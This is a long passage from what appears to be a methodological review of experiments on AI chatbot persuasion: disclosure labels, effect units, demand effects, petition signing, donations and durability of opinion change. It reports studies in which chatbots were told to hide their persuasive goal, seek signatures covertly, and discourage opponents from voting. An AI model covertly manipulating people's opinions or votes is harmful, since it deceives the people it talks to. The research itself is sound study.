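In the British experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 98–99% of participants who saw no AI label still said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Adding a prominent label before and during the conversation changed the persuasive effect by 0.06 points, and the 90% interval of −2.0 to 2.1 excludes a large reduction.

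The third group in that experiment saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. Their opinions moved 6.3 points, about half as far as those of the other groups. That was 6.8 points (4.4 to 9.3) less than with the label alone, a gap roughly twice that between the best and worst models in the last British experiment. These participants didn't leave early either, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no disclosure.

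This result is surprising because all 1,500 participants already knew that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. But the disclosure also revealed that the chatbot had been told to conceal its purpose, which may have put people off more than the purpose itself. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

Orchinik and Rand tested a gentler warning on 3,208 Americans. It was a short paragraph explaining that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present one side of an issue, without claiming that this chatbot was doing so. The researchers estimate that warnings reduced opinion change by 48.1% (36.8% to 59.5%). In one of the two experiments, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no clear difference. Trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly.

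The warning's effect looks larger as a percentage than in points. On the 0 to 100 scale, the warning reduced opinion change by an average of 2.1 points (0.7 to 3.4), a quarter of the 8.4-point change among unwarned participants. The figures differ because the researchers calculated each percentage within a single topic or persuasion strategy before averaging, so the average percentage and the average point change weight the two experiments differently. If some of the 8.4 points is drift, the warning removed more than a quarter of the real persuasion.

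Labels may matter more in medicine. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes research in which an AI label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this effect. The review also covers a study of 554 participants in which talking to a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when people thought they were talking to a human.

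For political opinions, it seems to matter much more whether people know what the chatbot is trying to do. A study that hides the chatbot's purpose, or describes the chatbot as neutral (as Lin and colleagues did), may find an effect about twice as large as it would with open disclosure. Both approaches are valid, since hiding the purpose resembles a covert campaign and disclosing it resembles a campaign that follows strict transparency rules.

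### Paid participants and assigned exposure

Paying participants ensures that they have the conversation, so the estimate is larger than the effect of only offering them one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that people could ignore a real campaign, but their experiment required at least two rounds of conversation. It therefore can't show whether disclosing a chatbot's purpose would also discourage people from talking to it.

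Experiments also tend to keep the more attentive volunteers. In the first of their two studies, Orchinik and Rand excluded 312 of 2,361 recruits for failing checks meant to catch inattentive people and automated accounts. Excluding them makes sense when testing whether a warning works, but people who read carefully probably take in more of a chatbot's arguments than the average person.

It is harder to say whether people who would choose to discuss politics with a chatbot are easier to persuade than paid participants. They may be more curious and open to argument, or they may follow politics closely and already have firm views. Researchers could learn more by offering the conversation to a random group and then surveying everyone, including those who decline.

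### One result in four units

Even two studies with the same design can look different if they report their results in different units. Suppose ratings of a policy average 43.7 in the control group, with a standard deviation of 25 points, and 50 in the treatment group. If the ratings follow a bell curve, and a rating above the midpoint of 50 counts as support, about 40% of the control group supports the policy, compared with 50% of the treatment group. The same effect can be reported as 6.3 points, 0.25 standard deviations (6.3 / 25), or a rise in support of about 10 percentage points.

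Another unit is the persuasion rate, which the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow used to compare studies of advertising, news and campaigning. It estimates what share of the people who could still be won over actually were, after adjusting for how many received the message:

*persuasion rate = (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y₀)*

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups who support the policy afterwards, e_T and e_C are the shares who received the message, and y₀ is the share who would support it without any message. If everyone in the treatment group has the conversation and nobody in the control group does, y₀ is the control group's 40%. The persuasion rate is then (0.10 / 1) × (1 / 0.60), or about 17%.

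Now suppose that only half of the treatment group has the conversation and support rises from 40% to 45%. The persuasion rate is still 0.05 / 0.5 × 1 / 0.60, or 17%, because it describes the people who had the conversation, while the rise of 5 percentage points describes everyone who was offered it.

A report might instead give the percentage of opponents who switched sides. Suppose each group has 100 people, 60 of whom are opponents at the start. In the control group, 5 opponents become supporters and 5 supporters become opponents, so support stays at 40%. In the treatment group, 13 opponents become supporters and 3 supporters become opponents, so support reaches 50%. The report could accurately give this figure as 22% (13 of 60), but 8% of opponents also switched in the control group. The persuasion rate differs from this 22% because it uses the net rise in support, so supporters who turn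 against the policy cancel out some of the converts.

The same shift in points can make more or fewer people switch sides, depending on how many start near the middle of the scale. The table compares the example above with an unpopular policy on which opinions vary less. Both cases assume full exposure and roughly bell-shaped ratings.

| Measure | Divided opinion | Unpopular policy |
|---|---|---|
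| Average rating, control and treatment | 43.7 and 50.0 | 20.0 and 26.3 |
| Standard deviation | 25 points | 15 points |
| Effect in points | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Share in support, control and treatment | 40% and 50% | 2.3% and 5.7% |
| Rise in support | 10 percentage points | 3.4 percentage points |
| Persuasion rate | 17% | 3.5% |

The effect on the unpopular policy looks larger in standard deviations but much smaller in the number of people who change sides. Ranking the rise of 20.3 percentage points that Chen and colleagues found for a tuition policy against the British average of 9.4 points therefore requires more information about the ratings.

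An effect expressed in standard deviations also depends on which spread researchers divide by. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr equate 3.7 points with 0.15 standard deviations in one calculation and 6.8 points with 0.25 in another, which implies spreads of about 25 and 27 points. That difference hardly matters, but dividing by the spread of people's changes instead of the spread of their ratings makes a larger difference. If ratings before and after have a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8, the changes have a standard deviation of about 16 points. An effect of 9 points is then 0.36 standard deviations of the ratings, or 0.57 standard deviations of the changes.

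### What happens when researchers pool the studies

A meta-analysis converts the results of separate studies to a common unit and combines them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Each result is the difference in persuasiveness between language models and human persuaders, measured in standard deviations with a small correction for sample size.

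Models and humans were about equally persuasive on average. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), or about half a point on a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points. This does not measure how far either of them moved opinion. *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, another version of the analysis, included eight studies and found a difference of 0.01.

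The individual results varied widely around the average. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance in who took part. This is unsurprising because the studies had little in common. Some asked people to rate a policy, one recorded whether quiz-takers followed the persuader's advice, and one asked how effective a vaccination message seemed, the kind of rating Chen and colleagues criticise.

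The researchers tested whether the model, the subject, and the format (conversation or static text) explained why results varied between studies. None of these features made a significant difference when examined alone, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation. In the combined analysis, the models' persuasiveness relative to humans appeared 0.49 standard deviations lower with static text than with conversation. The gap was only 0.05 when the researchers looked at format alone.

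A tenfold change like that is a reason for caution. The combined analysis estimates six numbers from 12 results, and model and format overlap heavily. In the published list of studies, every GPT-3 family result comes from static text and every Claude result comes from conversation. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, but the conversations were about politics and the static texts were health stories. The estimate for format therefore depends largely on comparing two very different GPT-4 studies. The combined analysis also implies that the GPT-3 family was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that their model may be fitting chance patterns in the data.

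The meta-analysis leaves out most of the large experiments because its search for studies ended in May 2025. In the 2026 contest, the AI's lead over ordinary Prolific workers was 8.2 points. Assuming a standard deviation of 25 points, that is about 0.33 standard deviations, well above the pooled estimate. Newer models probably explain part of the difference. The contest's long, fact-heavy conversations may also explain part of it, since more than half of the pooled results came from static text.

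### What a report needs to state

The best-known results come from studies whose designs differ in nearly every respect. The table lists averages for all participants who received no special disclosure or warning, except for the figure from Gallegos and colleagues, which covers all three labelling groups.

| Experiment | Result in points | Compared with | Issues | What participants knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
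| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 9.4 | No persuasive conversation | 707 positions, balanced between left and right | They might talk with an AI |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | 2.9 | The rival candidate's chatbot | Presidential election | The researchers called the AI neutral |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | About 13 | A neutral chat | Ten positions that debaters chose | Not whether their partner was human |
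| Gallegos and colleagues | 9.7 | Participants' own first ratings | Four little-discussed policies | AI author, human author or no author named |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 12.6 | Participants' own first ratings | 60 positions with large earlier effects | A campaign was promoting the policy |
| Orchinik and Rand | 8.4 | Participants' own first ratings | Housing and 15 broad political questions | No warning about persuasion |

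A reader can't tell from the results column which chatbot was the most persuasive. For its estimate to be comparable with others, a report has to describe the control group and what it did, how the researchers chose the issues, and what they told participants about the chatbot and its purpose. It should also give the model's instructions, the format and length of the exchange, and how many people declined, failed checks or left early.

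The main result should cover everyone assigned to a group, with figures for opponents shown separately. A report should give the effect in points, the average and standard deviation of the ratings in each group, and the share of people on each side of the midpoint before and after. With these figures, other researchers can calculate the effect in standard deviations, the rise in support and, if they also know how many people had the conversation, the persuasion rate. To count how many people switched sides in each direction, they need each participant's two ratings, which researchers can publish without names.

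## Does a changed survey answer mean a changed mind or changed behaviour?

Every estimate so far assumes that a changed rating means a changed mind. When the woman in the earlier example moves her rating of the minimum-wage statement from 40 to 52, she may have changed her mind. But she may also have worked out what the researchers hoped to see and answered accordingly, or felt it would be rude to tell a courteous chatbot that its arguments had failed. She may have clicked carelessly to finish and get paid. Or she may have answered honestly, but with the chatbot's arguments so fresh in her mind that she overlooked opposing reasons she would remember a few days later.

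Control groups don't remove these problems. A chatbot that talks about holidays gives participants no view to go along with, so comparing against it leaves the effect of eagerness to please in the estimate. Comparing a pro-Harris chatbot with a pro-Trump one, as Lin and colleagues did, doesn't help either. People who want to please would shift their answers towards Harris after one conversation and towards Trump after the other, which increases the measured difference between the groups.

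### Answering to please the researchers

Researchers can test for demand effects by telling some participants, chosen at random, what the study is meant to show. If people want to help but don't know how, telling them should make the effect larger. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and calculated

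*demand effect = (T − C among people told the hypothesis) − (T − C among people not told)*

where T and C are the average answers in the treatment and control groups. In one of the experiments, participants read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some of the articles stressed the group's right to free speech. In another, they chose between news items from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC. Some participants got a hint about the hypothesis and others got a full statement of it. In one survey, the researchers told some people that they expected a rise and others that they expected a fall. None of this made participants more likely to confirm the hypothesis.

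Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, the offer increased the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and about 5 in another. The offer made no detectable difference among people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics, who seemed less attentive.

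Inattention complicates the main result. In the first two surveys, stating the hypothesis or hinting at it raised the share of people who could later pick it from a list by only 5 to 22 percentage points. *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, discusses whether demand effects are missing only because participants aren't paying attention. Mummolo and Peterson also treat inattention as one reason demand effects are hard to produce.

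This limits how far their result applies to a persuasive conversation. In an ordinary survey experiment, each person sees one version of the material and has to guess what the other versions were. A persuading chatbot argues for one side for several minutes, and then participants answer the same questions again, so the hoped-for answer is fairly obvious. Participants also have to read and write replies, so they are less likely to miss what the chatbot is arguing. The Mechanical Turk workers changed their answers only when paid to, which suggests that people have little wish to help researchers, and this should apply to chatbot studies too. But chatbot studies probably lack the protection that comes from participants not noticing the material or not guessing the study's purpose.

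Other research gives a rough idea of how large demand effects might be. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, induced demand in 11 classic tasks and estimated bounds on its influence that averaged 0.13 standard deviations, or about 3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 52 studies and found that telling participants what was expected moved their answers in that direction by 0.21 standard deviations on average. On the same scale, that would be about 5 points, more than half of the 9.4-point average in the British experiments of 2025. The effects varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a moderate move away from the hypothesis to a large move towards it.

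The 5-point figure is probably too high for chatbot studies, because it comes from participants who were told outright what the researchers expected. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports three experiments on Prolific, the website that supplied the British participants, in which revealing the hypothesis made no detectable difference, even to attitudes towards social groups. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that the potential impact is limited.

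*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* describes a harsher test, in which researchers strongly pressured participants in the two conditions in opposite directions. The pressure did not eliminate or reverse real effects, but in larger online samples it produced some effects where none existed. Experimenter demand is therefore unlikely to explain all of a 9-point effect, but it could explain a 1-point effect in a very large study.

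A more direct test is to tell people what the chatbot is trying to do. If participants were changing their answers to please the researchers, this should increase opinion change, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions cut it roughly in half. These participants also reported arguing back more in their heads, by about half a point on a 7-point scale. However, the disclosure read rather like a warning, so participants who were eager to please might have concluded that the researchers wanted them to resist.

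*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured product choices instead of opinions. Some participants were told in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and they saw those products labelled as sponsored. Here too, knowing the chatbot's purpose did not make people more likely to go along with it. Of the informed participants, 55.5% chose a promoted product, compared with about 61% of those without the label and the briefing, and the difference was not statistically significant.

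Demand effects also don't easily explain why some chatbots persuade better than others. In a reply included in the published peer reviews of the election study, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues discuss versions of the chatbot that they told not to use facts and evidence. Those versions were significantly less persuasive in Canada and Poland. Participants could presumably tell which candidate each chatbot favoured, with or without facts, so people who only wanted to please the researchers should have changed their answers by about as much in both cases.

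### Politeness and carelessness

If politeness explains the results, people should change their answers more after talking to a chatbot they like, so one check is to ask how much they liked each chatbot. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants rated both a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgements and a control chatbot. They liked the two about equally and found them about equally convincing. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference.

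The comparison between AI and human persuaders provides a larger test of whether politeness explains changed answers. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like, but it persuaded them less. People are probably more reluctant to disappoint a person than a program, so politeness should have increased the measured persuasion. But participants also enjoyed the slowed conversations less, and gratitude for a pleasant chat could explain a little of the full-speed AI's lead.

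Salvi and colleagues found that people who had been persuaded valued the products they chose at least as much as people who had chosen without a chatbot promoting anything. Someone who picks a product to humour a chatbot would have little reason to value it afterwards.

Careless answers usually make an effect look smaller. If a fifth of the people in each group answer at random, a true effect of 9 points shrinks to 7.2 points (9 × 0.8). Carelessness can create an effect only if it pushes answers in one direction and is more common in one group, for example if a long argument leaves people so tired that they agree with every statement that follows. Researchers can catch this by wording some statements in favour of the policy and others against it, because anyone who agrees with them all will contradict herself.

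In the two petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also screened participants, removing 73 of 8,412 people and 66 of 10,317 for failing an attention check. Such checks catch people who aren't reading at all, but probably not those who read the questions but give them little thought.

### Arguments that are still fresh

People can honestly give a different rating after talking to a chatbot because its arguments are still fresh in their minds. When asked for a rating, they rarely recall one they had already formed. They weigh whatever reasons come to mind, and right after the conversation most of those reasons are the chatbot's. Attention checks, likeability ratings and hiding the study's purpose can't detect this, so researchers have to ask again later.

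Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the contest conversations, and could still detect a small part of the AI's effect. They argue that effects lasting for months are hard to reconcile with inattention or with people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This argument is good because someone who clicks carelessly in one survey has no reason to lean the same way in another months later, and few people would remember which answer had once seemed polite or helpful.

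But the argument covers only the part of the effect that lasted. Most of the effect disappeared, and that part could have come from flattery, arguments that were still fresh in memory, or a sincere change of mind that later reversed. Freshness therefore remains a concern, because an effect that depended on it would fade. Whether this matters depends on when people act. A voter will still have the chatbot's arguments in mind an hour after the conversation but may have forgotten them six months later.

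### Signing real petitions

Observing what people do avoids some of these problems. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Each participant chatted for about seven minutes, either with a model told to get a signature without revealing its purpose or with one that discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. The first experiment, in September 2025, used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second, in March 2026, kept GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 and added Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

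The petitions included calls for seats in parliament to match how people vote, for an end to the suffering of mother pigs and for limits on facial recognition. Signers also had to agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and participants could give up at any point.

The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other petition experiments and found these effects comparable to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messaging, though the earlier studies varied a lot.

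Participants may have signed the petition to please the researchers, because they knew they were in a study when they were asked. But signing is a bigger burden than moving a survey slider, since it can bring months of campaign emails. The organisation also gains a real signature, whatever the participant's motive.

### Why opinion change is a poor guide to action

The same experiments measured how much people supported the petition and the organisation behind it, so Hackenburg and colleagues could check whether the chatbots that changed attitudes most also gathered the most signatures. The first experiment compared 15 chatbot versions, combining five models with three kinds of instruction. The correlation between a version's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies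 in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

These correlations are weak evidence on their own, because they rest on only 15 and 8 data points. By a standard calculation, the 95% intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from about −0.60 to 0.79 in the second. A fairly strong relationship could have gone undetected, especially since the strategies differed little in how many signatures they gathered. The comparison across versions was also exploratory in the first experiment, though the researchers committed to it in advance for the second.

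Comparing the instructions given to the model provides stronger evidence that a change in attitude need not bring a matching change in behaviour. In the first experiment, telling the model to supply information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it raised signing by 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others. In the second experiment, the same approach was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at gathering signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would act and 23.7 for a version that could combine all the techniques.

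A likely reason is that the two outcomes depend on different people. In exploratory analyses, Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who already supported it. For example, a man may give a petition against child poverty the highest possible rating but never have thought of signing it. A chatbot that gets him to sign has changed his behaviour without changing his attitude. A sceptic may come to see the petition as reasonable but still decline to give her email address.

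Opinion change is still useful evidence that a chatbot can influence people, but it is a poor guide to which chatbot would get more people to act. If a developer makes a model less persuasive on opinion surveys, for example by limiting how many factual claims it makes, the model may gather just as many signatures. A study that measures only attitudes would also miss much of the effect on existing supporters, whom campaigns often most want to mobilise.

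### Keeping or giving away £1

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the AI's lead over human persuaders extends to donations. In the final experiment of their 2026 contest, 2,888 people each received a £1 bonus, had a conversation, and then decided how much of the bonus to give to Save the Children. They talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI about a non-political topic. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, an approach that had worked well in the petition study.

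| Conversation | Increase in giving over the neutral chat (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3 percentage points of the bonus (16.6 to 26.0) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6 percentage points of the bonus (1.5 to 11.6) |

Each percentage point is worth one penny, so compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised about 21p more per person and the canvassers about 7p more. Compared with the canvassers, the AI increased the share of people who donated by 6.0 percentage points and the average gift among donors by 12.9 percentage points of the bonus. The AI's advantage over humans therefore applies to donations as well as survey ratings. But neither the AI nor the canvassers seem to have created a lasting habit of giving, since neither effect was detectable when participants received a new bonus months later.

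Giving away part of a £1 bonus is an easy decision. The money had only just arrived, the charity was well known, and participants could donate without finding a bank card. Hackenburg and colleagues call the donation low-stakes and say the results may differ for large or recurring gifts and for votes.

The first petition experiment offers some evidence about acts that take more money or effort. Participants could give away part of a bonus of between £0.50 and £4, and the persuasive conversation increased giving by £0.08 on average. When the bonus was £2 or £4, the increase was £0.12, or roughly 4% of the bonus. Participants could also raise money by clicking a screen up to 100 times. The conversation added 2.3 clicks, but this increase was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. These effects are much smaller than the £1 result, but the chatbots in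 the petition experiment were trying to get signatures, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the money or effort required.

For small online acts, such as signing a petition or adding a pound to a purchase, the experiments closely resemble real situations. The main difference is that participants were paid to listen first. The experiments are a weaker guide to acts that take more money or effort. A monthly donation leaves less money for rent and can be cancelled, and getting vaccinated means making an appointment and turning up for it. A chatbot that can get someone to act immediately may have little effect on a decision that person has to carry out days later.

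### From stated votes to real ones

In the election study by Lin and colleagues, about 1 in 10 participants in Canada and Poland, and 1 in 25 in the United States, switched the candidate they said they would vote for. Some might have changed their answer anyway, so the randomised comparison reported earlier, with its gap of 3.1 percentage points in American support for Harris, is a safer measure of persuasion.

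One referee doubted that moving from 100 to 98 means much for someone who is firmly on one side, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. The number of stated switches answers that question. Another referee noted that the study had not measured real behaviour, such as turnout or donations. Stated votes don't settle that objection, and David Rand, a senior author, has cautioned against equating them with real behaviour.

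Two other reviewers, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, pointed out that a rating of 50 could mean someone supports both candidates equally, dislikes them equally or doesn't care. A person who doesn't care might name a candidate when asked and then not vote. The American conversations took place between 22 August and 2 November 2024, so some participants had nearly eleven more weeks of news and advertising before election day.

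Turnout also matters because the researchers told each chatbot to encourage voting among people who already supported its candidate and to discourage it among people who didn't. If voting works like petition signing, a chatbot's main effect could be to get existing supporters to vote, which would barely show up on a scale of candidate preference.

Researchers could check whether participants voted in the United States, where public records show who voted. Ballots are secret, so researchers can't check whom a participant chose. To estimate the chatbot's effect on that choice, they could offer it in some randomly selected voting districts but not in others and compare the official vote counts.

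## How long does the opinion change last?

Suppose the woman who moved from 40 to 52 on the minimum wage talked to the chatbot in September and votes in November. For the election, the important question is how much of the chatbot's influence is left after two months. Researchers can find out by surveying the same people again and calculating retention:

*retention = later effect / immediate effect*

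If the treatment group is 9 points above the control group right after the conversation and 3 points above it a month later, retention is 33%.

### Who comes back

Some participants never answer the later survey, and those who do may have responded differently to the chatbot from those who don't. Suppose the immediate effect is 10 points among all participants but 8 among those who answer both surveys, and the later effect is 4. Dividing 4 by 10 gives a persistence of 40%, but the people who answered both surveys kept 50% of the effect. Researchers therefore need to estimate the immediate effect using only those people, as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they followed up their 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders.

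Dropout can also differ between the groups, which distorts the measured effects. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, randomly assigned 2,877 Americans either to have no conversation or to chat with GPT-4o, which argued for transgender rights in terms of each participant's own moral values. In the chatbot group, 12.2% left before the first outcome questions, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Suppose warmth towards transgender people averaged 50 on a 0 to 100 scale in both groups, and the people who left averaged 20. The remaining chatbot group would then average about 54, and the chatbot would appear to have an effect of nearly 4 points even if it had changed no one's mind.

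Adjusting for first ratings removes much of this error. When Crabtree and colleagues did so, their estimate of the immediate effect on warmth fell from 5.2 points to 4.1. They also calculated Lee bounds, which show how far dropout could distort a result in the worst case. To do this, they removed people from the group with less dropout until both groups had lost the same share, taking out the highest ratings in one calculation and the lowest in another. The low end of the resulting range was −2.0 points for the immediate effect on warmth and −5.8 a week later, when more than half of the remaining participants had not returned.

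### Dividing one uncertain number by another

Even if everyone comes back, retention is hard to estimate precisely because both effects are uncertain. If their errors are independent, then roughly

*standard error of retention ≈ retention × √((SE₁/effect₁)² + (SE₂/effect₂)²)*

where 1 marks the immediate effect and 2 the later one. Take an immediate effect of 9 points with a standard error of 1.1, and a later effect of 3 points with a standard error of 1.5. Retention is 33%, but its standard error is 17 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0% to 67%. In practice, the two errors often go in the same direction because the same people answer both surveys, which narrows the interval somewhat.

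The American election study shows how misleading a single ratio can be. When Lin and colleagues surveyed participants again more than a month later, the gap in stated votes for Harris had gone from 3.1 percentage points to 3.0, while the gap for Trump had fallen from 2.2 points to 0.04. Retention was therefore 97% for one candidate and 2% for the other after the same conversations. This difference is more likely to be due to chance than to be real, since the intervals around the later effects are wide and overlap (0.4 to 5.5 points for Harris and −2.6 to 2.6 for Trump).

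### What the follow-up surveys found

Two of the follow-ups concern feelings about political parties. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had Democrats chat for five minutes with a bot that played a typical Republican or with one that debated cats versus dogs, then asked how warmly the participants felt towards Republicans. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) varied which party a chatbot claimed to belong to and whether it agreed with the participant. They presented their later survey as an unrelated study, which makes it less likely that participants answered to please the researchers.

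The table lists the results in order of delay. Effects are in points, except those on donations, which are in percentage points of a £1 bonus.

| Study and outcome | Delay | Immediate effect | Later effect (95% interval) | Retention | Share surveyed again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues: warmth towards Republicans | 1 week | 9.8 | 1.0 (−0.4 to 2.5) | 11% | 84% |
| Crabtree and colleagues: warmth towards transgender people | 1 week | 3.9 | 1.7 (−0.7 to 4.7) | 43% | 43% |
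| Kim and colleagues: narrowing of the gap in warmth between the parties | At least 4 weeks | 5.3 | Not significant | – | 82% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: policy attitudes | 1 month | About 10 | About 4 | 36% and 42% | – |
| Lin and colleagues, United States: candidate preference | Over a month | 2.9 | About 0.8, not significant | 26% | 84% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: AI's lead over canvassers in donations | About 4.5 months | 14.7 | 1.4 (−2.2 to 5.0) | 10% | – |
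| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: policy attitudes, AI | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% | 69% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: policy attitudes, human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% | 69% |

Retention in the table doesn't fall steadily as the delay grows. It was 11% after a week for warmth towards Republicans and around 40% after a month for policy attitudes in Britain, so the outcome and the issue may matter as much as the delay. Feelings about the other party might return to normal especially quickly because following the news reminds people of them.

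The 11% may also be too low. A week after the chat, many Democrats rated Republicans at or near zero, the bottom of the scale, which makes the average a poor summary. Lira Luttges and colleagues therefore also compared people's ranks, from coldest to warmest. On that measure, the later effect was statistically significant, but only about 21% of the original effect remained.

In the study of transgender rights, how long the effect lasted depended on what was measured. The effect on intentions, such as signing a petition, fell from 0.23 standard deviations to 0.04, while the effect on agreement with statements about equal rights barely changed, from 0.088 to 0.087. Crabtree and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of lasting change, because none of the later effects was significant in their most careful analysis. But an effect can lose significance without shrinking if fewer people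 answer the later survey. The later interval for agreement, −0.02 to 0.20, includes both zero and twice the original effect.

The British figures of 36% and 42% come from two sets of conversations with GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues report these percentages, and the 4-point figure in the table is an estimate based on them. David Rand, a senior author, told the news agency AFP that around half of the effect remained, which is higher than either percentage.

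The 2026 contest has the longest follow-up, but how much of the effect remained is uncertain. Dividing the ends of the follow-up interval by AI's immediate effect of 12.9 points gives retention of 3% to 26%. The same calculation for human persuaders gives a range from below zero to 26%, so it is unclear whether AI's effects fade more slowly. There is stronger evidence that AI's effect was still larger at follow-up, when its lead was 1.5 points (interval 0.5 to 2.4), down from an immediate lead of 5.6 points.

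Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister this follow-up, meaning they had not publicly committed to its analysis before collecting data. Return rates were similar after conversations with AI and with humans, and the lead remained after correcting for dropout. Participants averaged about four conversations, and some discussed the same issue in more than one study. Someone in the control group for an issue might therefore have heard a persuasive case about it later, which would make the groups more alike at follow-up and make retention look lower.

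The follow-up could not rule out a modest lasting effect on donations. At the top of the interval, AI would still be 5 percentage points ahead of the canvassers, about a third of its original lead.

### Why the American "third" is doubtful

Lin and colleagues' own headline estimate for the United States is that slightly more than a third of the effect persisted, rather than the 26% in the table. They had a good reason to look for another method. Their immediate effect was only 2.9 points, so comparing the two groups a month later could easily miss whatever was left. Instead, they asked whether the people who moved most during the conversation were also furthest from their starting point at the follow-up:

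*Y₃ − Y₁ = a + r(Y₂ − Y₁) + cY₁ + e*

Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ are a person's ratings before the conversation, right after it and at the follow-up. The estimate of r, which is interpreted as retention, is 0.34 (0.23 to 0.44). It falls to 0.25 if the effect is assumed to have vanished among the 16% who didn't return.

But r can be well above zero even if the chatbot persuades nobody. Suppose two women both first rate a candidate at 46. One means it and answers 46 every time. The other usually feels closer to 50 but happened to answer low, so she answers 50 after the conversation and 50 again a month later. Her change seems to have lasted perfectly, although her first answer was just slightly off. Adjusting for the first rating doesn't help, because both women gave the same one.

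If random variation of this kind were the only source of change, and equally large in every survey, r would equal ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two ratings. With a correlation of 0.95, r would be 0.49, higher than the estimate of 0.34. Lin and colleagues found that their method recovered the true retention in simulated data, but they included random error only in the follow-up rating, so the simulations could not have revealed this problem.

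Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, but the resulting estimate, that 26% of the effect remained after a month, is not significantly different from zero. The American study is therefore compatible with a quarter or a third of the effect lasting a month, but also with none.

### A fast loss and then a slower one

The British results, with roughly 40% left after a month and 14% after a median of ten months, don't fit a constant rate of decay. At a constant rate, an effect keeps the same share of its remaining size each month:

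*effect after t months = immediate effect × kᵗ*

If the effect shrinks to 0.42 of its size each month (k = 0.42), about 0.02% of it (0.42¹⁰) is left after ten months. An immediate effect of 12.9 points would shrink to 0.002 points, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured 1.9. Even if everyone had answered the follow-up after only five months, the predicted effect would be 0.17 points, below the lower end of their interval. For 14% to remain after ten months, k would have to be about 0.82. In that case, 82% of the effect should have remained after one month, twice the share in the 2025 experiment.

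Both figures are consistent with an effect that fades quickly at first and then more slowly, but two figures aren't enough to determine how slowly it fades later. The table below compares two assumptions. In the "permanent remainder" column, 14% of the effect never fades, while the rest shrinks by about two-thirds each month. In the "slow fading" column, the short-lived part of the effect is gone by the end of the first month, and the remaining 42% then shrinks by 11.5% a month.

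| Months after the conversation | Constant rate | Permanent remainder | Slow fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 7% | 17% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 14% | 14% |
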